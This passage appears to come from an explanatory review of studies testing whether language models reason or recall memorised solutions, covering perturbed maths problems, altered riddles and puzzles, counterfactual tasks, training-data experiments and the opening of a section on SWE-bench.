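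Most of the remaining errors involve images. Kelly and colleagues classify 73% of wrong answers as failures of visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions or paths and another 23% to miscounted objects. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), so they would account for many of the errors even if they were no harder than text. But questions with images also produced about twice as many errors per prompt as text-only questions. More reasoning time helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. The exam's overall scores are therefore better evidence about how reliably models read pictures than about the written reasoning that GSM8K and AIME test.

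## Problems changed so that the old solution no longer works

A model that has memorised a method can still get the right answer after the names, numbers or wording of a problem change, but not after a change that makes the method fail. Wrong answers to the changed problem can also be evidence that the model reused the old method, because few other mistakes would give, say, exactly $21 for Mara's profit instead of $49.

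A lower score on such problems can have three causes. The model may recall the old solution, the new problem may be harder, or the model may know the method but lack the output space or tools to carry it out. Recall tends to produce the old answer, even if the new problem is easier. Greater difficulty produces more varied errors, which would also appear on equally hard problems with no famous original. Errors from a lack of space or tools become rarer when the model has a higher output limit or can run a program.

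### Competition problems

Huang and colleagues gave 18 models the hardest MATH problems along with a simple and a hard perturbation of each. The simple versions mostly have new numbers. The students who wrote the hard versions might raise the degree of a polynomial or make a number too large for trial and error. The researchers did not let the models run code, because a brute-force search program easily solves many of the problems. The table shows the accuracy of six models in percent.

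| Model | Originals | Simple versions | Hard versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

o1-mini did as well on the simple versions as on the originals but lost 16 points on the hard ones. Its drop was similar whether the original came from MATH's training problems (15 points) or its test problems (17 points), so training on the official training set probably didn't cause it. The more advanced mathematics in the hard versions must explain part of the drop.

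Individual errors show recall more clearly. One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12, because 10 of the 120 possible groups do. In the hard version, the three people speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The second speaker can be any of the ten people, the first can be either neighbour, and the third must be the other neighbour. That gives 20 of 720 ordered choices, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failed attempts, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

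Huang and colleagues read 20 cases in which a model had solved an easier version of a problem but failed the hard one. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods or assumptions. With so few cases, the true share for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. In total, o1-mini failed 56 hard problems after solving an easier version, so 40% would be about 22 problems, which would account for roughly half of the 16 percentage points it lost.

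Models less often repeat the original problem's answer. Of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers on the hard problems, nine (15%) were the correct answer to the original, and for most models the share was below 10%. This count misses errors in which the old method leads to a new wrong number, or in which a model recalls only what the original asked for. In one altered problem that asked only for the smallest solution of an equation, o1-mini correctly found both solutions, 10 and 13, and gave both, as the original would have required.

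Putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt could mislead models that reuse old methods blindly. With this example, o1-mini failed 24 hard problems it had solved before and solved 24 it had failed. Huang and colleagues conclude that the example misled the model about as often as it helped. But random variation between attempts would also produce equal numbers of gains and losses, and only repeated runs without the example could show how much of the switching was due to chance. The example helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet on balance, raising its accuracy on the hard problems from 38.7% to 49.5%, while an unrelated solved problem raised it only to 40.9%.

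These models all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones have little left to gain on the unaltered problems. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on Vals AI's *MATH 500*, which uses a selection of them, with 96.4%. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. *RIDE* (2025) tested 23 models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, on problems rewritten to be harder, and found an average relative drop of 21.7%. Weak models strongly affect that average. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fall from 16.7% to 3.3% on one test counts as a drop of 80%. Because the rewritten problems are meant to be harder, these drops are poor evidence of recall.

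### Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

Greater difficulty is a weak explanation for a wrong answer when the change makes the problem easier. In one problem, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream from A to B in 8 hours, with a current of 3 km/h, and the question is how long the return trip takes. The distance is 18 × 8 = 144 km, so the return trip at 12 km/h takes 12 hours. In the changed version, the boat drifts with the current from A to B for 8 hours, so the distance is only 24 km and the return trip takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1 answered 12 hours to both versions.

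This example comes from *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, RoR-Bench, has 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese and 57 pairs with images. The originals are mostly brain teasers and children's puzzles from the internet that leading models could already solve. Annotators changed a condition in each original so that it needed a completely different solution, and moderators checked the changed problems for errors and ambiguity. The table shows scores on the text problems in percent. For the last column, the prompt also included a guarantee that the problem was correct and an instruction to follow its literal meaning.

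| Model | Originals | Altered | Altered, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 80.0 | 25.1 | 29.2 |

The instruction tests whether models treated the changed condition as a typo and corrected it. It recovered about a fifth of o1's loss and much less of DeepSeek-R1's, so deliberate correction explains only a small part of the drop. The instruction also made Gemini 2.0 Pro so literal that its score on the original problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, it responded that the problem had not defined fairness.

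Some of the altered problems have no solution. o1 identified only 13.8% of these, and DeepSeek-R1 only 3.1%. Even with the instruction and a solved example of an impossible problem, the scores rose only to 41.3% and 11.3%. But these make up only 32 of the 158 text problems, and without them o1 would still have scored only about 34% on the altered problems.

Choosing original puzzles that models could already solve makes the drop in scores somewhat larger than it would be on a random selection. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses a stronger selection. Contributors edited famous puzzles until the solution was trivial, then checked that large models still gave the old answer and started again if they didn't. Such a collection proves that these failures exist but not how common they are.

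Models that reason at length do better on some altered puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of the 149 altered puzzles in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and missed three that GPT-4o solved. On RoR-Bench, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same with and without its reasoning mode.

The best evidence that memory causes such errors comes from riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick by having him leave on Monday. They wrote 30 such pairs and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 100 people, each of whom saw six items. The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of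 the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% of them correctly, compared with 50.5% of the real ones.

The human results rule out that the altered riddles were harder or hopelessly unclear, and 90.8% of the models' errors on them came from looking for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and measured how closely it could reproduce the rest. When a model had memorised a riddle more fully, it was more likely to solve that riddle but less likely to solve the altered version. General ability can't easily explain these opposite effects.

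The models answered with extended reasoning switched off, so these scores are a poor guide to their best performance. Scores also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose score fell the least, usually gave the straightforward answer to the altered riddles and averaged 91% over both types.

### Familiar tasks under new rules

Changing the rules of a familiar task can also make the usual method give wrong answers. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 46 and 37, a solver starts with 6 + 7 = 13, which is one nine and four ones, writes 4 and carries 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84, whereas a model that adds in base 10 out of habit answers 83.

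*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary tasks with versions whose rules had been changed, which it calls counterfactual. It covered 11 tasks and tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, according to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023). The models did consistently and substantially worse under the changed rules, but in most cases still beat random guessing. A separate check tested whether they understood the rules. For arithmetic in base 9, such a check could ask which number comes after 38 (the answer is 40). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding the rules explains little of its drop.

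Lack of practice might explain more. A person who knows exactly how base 9 works will still add more slowly and make more mistakes in it than in base 10. The comprehension check doesn't test for this, but the types of errors could help identify the cause. Answers like 83 would suggest the model had reverted to base 10, while varied errors in carrying would suggest it was using the right method badly.

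Planning problems can also be disguised without any change to their logic. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld, which *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) introduced under that name, replaces the words for objects and actions, so "stack" might become "feast". Another version uses random strings instead. A conventional planning program solves all three versions equally easily, because it doesn't use the meanings of the words.

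Early language models solved almost no planning problems whose wording had been disguised. In *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests, GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 problems disguised with misleading words (Mystery Blocksworld) and 12 of 600 disguised with random strings. By 2024, Llama 3.1 405B could solve 62.6% of the undisguised problems, but *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) found that no ordinary language model, including Llama, reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. Reasoning models did considerably better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the undisguised problems, 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems and 37.3% of those with random strings.

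o1-preview did not find random strings easier than misleading words, which suggests that misleading words were not the main obstacle. Keeping track of meaningless names may be difficult in itself, or the model may have seen the older Mystery problems during training. As with scrambled text, a model can fail to decode the problem or fail to solve it once decoded. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* suggests providing a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld. A model that can combine reasoning steps should then do almost as well as on the plain version.

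### Letter-string analogies

A dispute over letter puzzles has produced better evidence about both practice and tools. In one such puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. The last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet, so the answer is i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy, including this one, and argued that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

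Critics replied that GPT-3 might know the alphabet too well for this to be a fair test. *Response* (2023) changed the order of the letters and the size of the step. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also used made-up alphabets and checked that the solvers understood them. In an alphabet that begins m, q, a, t, z, if m q a changes to m q t, then q a t changes to q a z. A solver that relies on the ordinary alphabet would answer q a u. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse with unfamiliar alphabets, while people did about as well as before.

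In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu attributed the low scores on problems with unfamiliar alphabets to poor counting. Solving these problems requires finding a letter's position and counting forward from it, and language models of the time counted badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it performed at roughly the human level. Without code, its scores were about as low as those the critics had found.

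Both sides are partly right. To write a useful program, GPT-4 had to work out the rule that links the strings, so an unfamiliar alphabet did not stop it from finding the analogy. But it did not need a program for the ordinary alphabet, probably because it had memorised which letter follows which. Its original success therefore relied on both a fairly general ability to find the rule and a memorised way of applying it.

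Newer models differ greatly on these problems. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five such models, apparently without code, on 1,200 problems each in a shuffled alphabet. The table shows their accuracy in percent for steps of one and two letters.

| Model | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
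| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

In earlier research, people scored 51.5% on the two-letter version. GPT-5.4's result is high enough that any drop must be small, and it suggests that a language model can now do the counting that once required a program. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% on the one-letter version. Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so the other models' lower scores could reflect general weakness as well as reliance on the familiar order. Some of the weakness is specific to one task, since Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of the two-letter sequences that contained a wrong letter but averaged about 75% on the other five tasks. All the problems used the same shuffled alphabet, so a different order might give somewhat different results.

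### Puzzles that grow

Researchers can also make a puzzle larger without changing its rules, much as Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses to the problems in GSM-Symbolic. The method for solving it still works, but a memorised answer is no longer enough. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with four puzzles, the best known of which is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver must move a pile of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. A program checked every move.

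Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. In a wider comparison, all five reasoning models fell to near-zero accuracy beyond some puzzle size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write shorter chains of reasoning, even though most were well below their output limits.

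One wrong move makes the whole answer wrong, so scores can collapse like this without a sudden failure of reasoning. With a 1% chance of error at each move, a model would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and almost no ten-disk puzzles. But a constant error rate can't fully explain Claude's results. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, and its first error typically came after about 100 moves with ten disks but before the 50th with twelve. Its error rate per move therefore seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle.

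The most informative experiment gave the models the algorithm in the prompt, so they only had to carry it out. Their accuracy still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle sizes as without it, in both the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle about swapping checkers, so difficulty in finding the method can't explain the collapse. The models had trouble following a known procedure for hundreds of steps, possibly because errors accumulated, because output length was limited, or both.

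*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of its writing, attributes the failures to output limits, arguing that a model may cut its answer short because it detects that the full list of moves won't fit. This is plausible for the largest puzzles. If each move takes about ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves, enough for twelve disks (4,095 moves) but not for thirteen (8,191). However, the models began to fail at around eight disks, where the list would take only about 2,550 tokens. The *Comment* also recommends accepting other forms of solution. A model that could write a correct program for the puzzle but not list the moves would have the method and lack only the ability to execute it at length.

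The objection to the river-crossing puzzle is stronger. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that six or more pairs can't cross in that boat, so every solver would score zero. The paper therefore repeats the experiment with only solvable puzzles, which separates failures of reasoning from impossible tasks.

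Impossible puzzles don't explain all the river-crossing failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the solvable puzzle with three pairs, making only about four valid moves before its first error. The solution takes only 11 crossings, so output limits can't explain this failure either. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples because larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web. The puzzle may also be harder to plan than the Tower of Hanoi, since the solver has more possible moves at each step.

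These results come from models of early 2025 and are little guide to the puzzle size at which current models would fail, if they fail at all. Soon afterwards, as Quanta Magazine recounts, reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open research problem. Both feats require long chains of correct steps, so the collapse on puzzles was not a general limit on how far language models can reason.

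### Symbolic mathematics

Testing models with and without computer tools can show how much of a drop comes from faulty execution, and *ASyMOB* (2025) makes this comparison. It covers university-level integrals, limits, differential equations and algebraic simplification, with no text to interpret. Its 17,092 problems include original questions and many variants that change numbers or symbols, or insert a factor equal to 1. For example, multiplying x cos x by sin²x + cos²x leaves its integral unchanged, but a model that has memorized the integral can use it only if it recognizes that the added factor is 1.

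The Ramanujan Machine research group reports that success rates on its benchmark fell by up to 70% on some kinds of variant. The rates of the strongest models tested, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell much less. Some weaker models improved by more than 30% on altered problems when they could run Python, while the strongest gained little, so algebra errors seem to explain part of the weaker models' drop. The gain may overstate that part, because mathematical software can often find an integral even when the model using it couldn't have identified the method.

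On a few integrals, the language models and standard algebra software each failed alone, but the software succeeded after a model simplified the expression. The model must have contributed a step that the software could not find.

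## Experiments that link errors to the training data

When a model fails an altered problem, its training data may have contained nothing similar, or the problem may be hard. Tests of a finished commercial model can't separate these explanations, because outsiders can't search the training data. Even proof that the exact question never leaked would not be enough, because the model may have seen the same problem with different numbers. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Physics of Language Models* and add that it may be impossible to certify any model trained on internet text as free of contamination.

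Researchers can study how errors relate to the training data in two ways. They can write all the training data themselves and train a model from scratch, so that they know exactly what is new to it. This gives firm results, but only about small, artificial models. They can also test whether a finished model that people use makes more errors as a task or an answer becomes rarer in ordinary text, which gives indirect evidence about whether its errors depend on the training data.

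### Problems longer than any in training

Ye and colleagues trained small models on iGSM, their generator of artificial grade-school problems. The program generates a network of quantities, such as the number of film studios in each school and backpacks in each studio, and sets which ones depend on which others. It then writes a sentence for each relation, shuffles the sentences and adds a question about one quantity. To keep the arithmetic easy, iGSM keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 gives 7. A problem's length is the number of arithmetic operations in its solution.

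The training problems had up to 21 operations, and the hardest test problems had 28 to 32. No test problem shared a solution template with a training problem. The standard model, which has 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, could not have memorised the templates, because there are at least 90 trillion of them for problems with 21 operations. It solved 99.5% of new problems with 21 operations, 96.0% of those with 28 and 84.3% of those with 32. A program checked every step as well as the final answer.

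The decline is steeper than the added length alone would cause. If each operation carried the same risk of error, a model that solves 99.5% of problems with 21 operations would solve 99.2% of those with 32. The actual accuracy implies an error rate per operation about 20 times as high. The model had therefore learned a procedure that works beyond its training data, but less reliably as problems get longer.

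The model's internal states suggest that it plans. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read from these states whether the answer depends on a given quantity. Before the model had written any of its solution, the classifiers correctly labeled 95.5% of the quantities in problems with 32 operations. Many wrong steps also had a cause visible in the model's states, which already marked a quantity as ready to calculate when it wasn't. The number of layers mattered more than the number of parameters. On the longest problems, a 20-layer model scored 87.4%, while a 4-layer model about twice its size scored 27.3%.

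The test problems differed from the training problems only in length and template, with the same vocabulary, sentence patterns and solution format. Ye and colleagues decline to apply their findings directly to models like GPT-4.

### Chains of steps that did not transfer

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* and reached a far more pessimistic conclusion. They trained models to apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem applies two operations in turn, and the model has to write the intermediate string before the final one.

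When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, the models got everything right. When training covered three of the four possible pairs and the test used the fourth, they got 0.01% right. The intermediate string was always correct, but the final answer was almost always wrong. When a model was trained only on letter replacement followed by the move and tested on the reverse order, its final answers were all correct, because the order doesn't affect the result, but its intermediate strings were all wrong. The model had apparently still applied the operations in the order used in training.

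Changing the string length was just as damaging. Models trained only on four-letter strings solved none of the problems with strings of two, three, five or six letters, and often added or dropped letters to make four.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on the task, fell from 100% to 32.3% at a noise level of 5%. This is the least convincing of their tests, because some edits remove letters from the string itself. Either the original answer is then impossible to recover, or the model is given a shorter string as well as an unfamiliar format.

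### How both results can be right

The iGSM models were trained on problems of many lengths and a practically unlimited variety of templates, so they could do well only by learning a procedure that applied to all of them. But a model trained on three pairs of operations can fit its data perfectly by learning three separate routines, and training does not penalise this. Likewise, training data with only four-letter strings does not show what should change when a string has five letters.

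Two further results from Zhao and colleagues support this explanation. The models quickly learned an unseen pair once examples of it made up about 0.015% of additional training data. Results on new lengths also improved when the researchers packed training texts together to expose the model to a range of lengths, but not when they padded every text to the same length.

The theory in the paper leaves room for both outcomes too. Zhao and colleagues prove that

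test error ≤ training error + 2B · Δ + a sampling term,

where B is the largest possible error on one item and Δ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any event. For iGSM, the event "more than 21 operations" has probability 0 in training and 1 in the longest tests, so Δ is 1, its maximum. The bound then allows any error at all, yet the 12-layer model still solved 96.0% of problems with 28 operations. A large distance from the training data removes the guarantee of success, but it doesn't make failure inevitable.

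The objection that such small models may not represent large ones is harder to answer. Zhao and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and saw the same pattern at every size. They also fine-tuned two existing models. On the unseen pair, Llama 3 solved 8.5% of the problems and Qwen3, with 14 billion parameters, solved 0.01%. But fine-tuning on one narrow routine may stop a model from using its more flexible abilities, so these failures reveal little about the original models. Commercial models also learn from far more varied text than either study used. The experiments show that next-word training can produce either a procedure that extends to longer problems or fluent steps without such a procedure. They don't show which of these a particular commercial model has learned for a particular task.

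Newer work applies the approach to richer problems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 156,000 chess puzzles for the later stage of training and 1,480 for testing. The two sets share no board positions, which rules out recall of a position, but the same tactic can appear in both, so the separation is weaker than iGSM's.

### Common and rare answers

For finished models, researchers can use frequency in web text as a stand-in for the unknown training data. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that models trained to guess the next word would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. One of their tests used rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoding it takes the same steps whatever the message.

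"Embers of Autoregression" tested whether GPT-4 decodes a simple cipher less accurately when the hidden message is an unlikely sentence. The likely messages were 100 sentences from news articles. The less likely ones were the same sentences with some words replaced by improbable words of the same length, and the least likely set also had most of its word order shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the least likely ones. Trouble with spelling is unlikely to explain the gap, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

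Bayes' rule explains why they expected this result:

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) · P(message).

Only one message fits a given cipher text, so a perfect decoder could ignore how natural the message is. A decoder that is unsure of some letters will tend to choose the most natural of several possible messages. GPT-4's mistakes often seemed to fit this pattern. For example, with a shift of 12, it decoded a sentence about something that was not exactly planned as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

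A person who decoded a message badly might also fill the gaps with a plausible guess, so the effect is not unique to language models. But it does show that GPT-4 was not reliably following the letter-by-letter procedure.

McCoy and colleagues also compared common and rare versions of the task. GPT-4 did much better on rot-13 than on rot-2, which shifts letters two places. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common in web text, but it also has another advantage. Because 13 is half of 26, shifting the letters forwards or backwards gives the same result, so a model that shifts them in the wrong direction still gets the right answer. The comparison of likely and unlikely messages avoids this confounder because both use the same cipher.

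McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on the cipher was higher but still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare versions of a task had mostly closed, but it reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with the same letter, o1-preview sorted them into alphabetical order better than into reverse order.

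A benchmark that records only final answers can also miss differences in how many tokens a task takes. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens on the rarer task.

Later results suggest that the strongest models now lose little accuracy on simple tasks when the material is rare in training data. For example, GPT-5.4 scored nearly perfectly on letter analogies in a shuffled alphabet, which is very unlikely to be common in that data.

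Web frequency is only a rough guide to which answers a model has learned to favor. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a more direct measurement for small open-weight models, which is to ask them for the shift behind strings of random letters. Such strings contain no message, so all 26 shifts are equally plausible, and any consistent preference must come from the model.

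### Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

A model can acquire both recall and general procedures from the same training, although the studies so far treat them as alternatives. Xie, Huang and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ana says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights." Ana must be a knight and Ben a knave. If Ben instead says "We are of different kinds", Ana must be the knave and Ben the knight, but the same method solves the puzzle.

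Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on such puzzles and then changed one statement, or part of one, in each. Their memorisation score is

accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 45 of those 90 again after the change, its score is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. On training puzzles with eight people, the fine-tuned models scored about 50%.

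Like the "reasoning gap" on the MATH variants, this score rises if a model makes random mistakes. Scores were generally higher on puzzles from the training data than on new ones, which is better evidence of memorisation.

The same training also taught the models to solve new puzzles. Before training, GPT-4o-mini solved almost no puzzles with eight people. After training on 10,000 such puzzles that included only the final answers, it solved 52% of new ones. Guessing would succeed once in 256 attempts, so learning the answer format can't explain the gain. Training on puzzles with one number of people usually also improved results on puzzles with other numbers.

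For Llama 3, the memorisation score rose during training while the share of solved puzzles that the model failed after a change dropped. Both can happen because the score also depends on accuracy. For instance, a model might first solve 40 of 100 puzzles and fail 24 of those after a change, then later solve 95 and fail 48. Its score doubles from 24% to 48%, but that share drops from 60% to about 50%. A model can therefore have a high memorisation score on training puzzles while getting better at solving new ones.

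But the fine-tuned models solved almost none of the puzzles when Xie and colleagues reversed the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. As with arithmetic in base 9, practice under the usual rule did not carry over to the new one.

### Training on variants

Developers can train models on the kinds of altered problems they fail. This may make the models robust in general, or it may only add those particular changes to the training data. Some results clearly fit the narrower interpretation. For example, after Phi-3.5-mini was trained on problems with one added clause, its score fell on problems with two.

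Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, tried to avoid needing an endless supply of variants by teaching models the structure that the variants share. Their system replaces the numbers in a problem with symbols. The model then writes a solution in those symbols, and ordinary software puts the numbers back and calculates the answer. Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts and earns more reward for a correct answer and for a symbolic solution that closely matches a reference.

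The table shows the accuracy (%) of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest model in the study. The last two columns come from GSM-Plus, which alters every GSM8K test problem.

| Method | GSM-Symbolic originals | New names and numbers | GSM-Plus originals | With a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight solved examples | 95.0 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 76.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on GSM8K | 96.0 | 88.1 | 93.4 | 81.5 |
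| AbstRaL | 91.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 | 82.3 |

AbstRaL nearly eliminates the drop in scores when a problem's names and numbers change, but much of the improvement comes from lower scores on the original problems. The drop is 7.1 points smaller than with ordinary reinforcement learning because scores are 5.0 points lower on the originals and 2.1 points higher on the variants. Gao and colleagues suggest that the method may reduce overfitting to familiar problems. It may also make the model less capable.

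AbstRaL's robustness to new numbers is partly built into its design. The system replaces numbers with symbols, so the model receives the same input whether a problem contains 48 or 72. Distractors are a fairer test of what the model has learned. With distractors, AbstRaL beat ordinary reinforcement learning by less than a percentage point on the larger model, but by much more on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which scored 36.5% compared with 15.2%. Most of the improvement on distractors seems to come from a solution format in which the model lists sub-questions and quotes the facts it needs for each. Without that format, the larger model's score fell to 66.8%.

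Some of the benefits carried over to other tasks. The larger model's score on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning problems, rose from 43.7% to 54.8%. On MATH its score rose only from 83.5% to 83.9%, and on the 2024 AIME it solved one more of the 30 problems.

Studies from 2026 differ on how far training on generated problems transfers to other problems. *Witness* (2026) trained two Qwen models on 22 puzzle games and found gains on games whose rules were absent from training. *LegoEnv* (2026) trained one of those models, Qwen3.8-27B, on 1,516 generated tasks for AI agents. The pass rate on separate tasks rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, but the gain was not statistically significant. The reward on the training tasks kept rising after the pass rate had levelled off.

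*LegoEnv* also found that supervised training on its tasks made two weaker models five to eight points worse at recognising requests that none of their tools could meet. Every training task required the model to change something, so declining was never correct. Training on generated problems can thus teach models to rely on a new surface cue even as it removes an old one.

The method a model learns may matter more than how closely its training tasks resemble the test. To solve 3x + 7 = 40, a model can subtract and divide, or it can try one number after another. Both work on small problems, but only the first remains practical when the numbers get large. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that models that derived their answers did better on harder problems than models that tried candidates in turn. Adding training tasks that were less like the test improved the results because those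 tasks encouraged derivation.

Even after successful training, a model can be much less accurate on harder problems. *Wan-R1* (2026) describes a video model that learned to solve easy mazes by reinforcement learning. It scored 97.0% on easy mazes and 57.2% on hard ones. A version that learned from solved examples did worse on both, scoring 40.1% on easy mazes and 6.0% on hard ones.

Higher scores on new tasks don't always mean a model can solve new kinds of problems. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) notes that earlier studies of transfer from puzzles to mathematics either included mathematics in the training data or mainly measured success on a single attempt at fairly easy problems. A model might do better on a single attempt because it now reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. To test whether it can solve more problems than before, researchers need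 to give it many attempts at each one.

Training on generated problems can also make perturbation benchmarks less reliable as tests of robustness. In *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*, Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) improve small models' mathematics by representing problems as variables and constraints, changing those, and adjusting the difficulty to the model. Researchers build perturbation benchmarks in a similar way. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses GSM-Symbolic's own templates as a task in a study of reinforcement learning. A model trained on those templates could score well on new GSM-Symbolic variants without being robust to any other change.

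## From benchmark questions to real use in software and medicine

Perturbation benchmarks change the question, but they still give the model a complete problem and grade its reply against an answer key. People who use a model at work leave out details, add requirements later and judge the result by whether they can use it. Studies of these conditions can reveal failures that altered questions would not, such as a programming model never asking for a missing detail. These studies are also less controlled, because the requests, the tasks and the standard of success often change together, which makes it harder to tell what lowered a score.

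### Building SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of 2,294 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, meaning a bug report or a request for a change, that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code. The edit must then pass two groups of hidden tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes after the developers' own fix. The second checks that the rest of the program still works.

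The developers wrote these tests to check one fix, so the tests can reject other correct fixes. In one task, the issue describes a program that ignores a setting called "copy". The hidden test passes only if the program gives a warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the model can't see.

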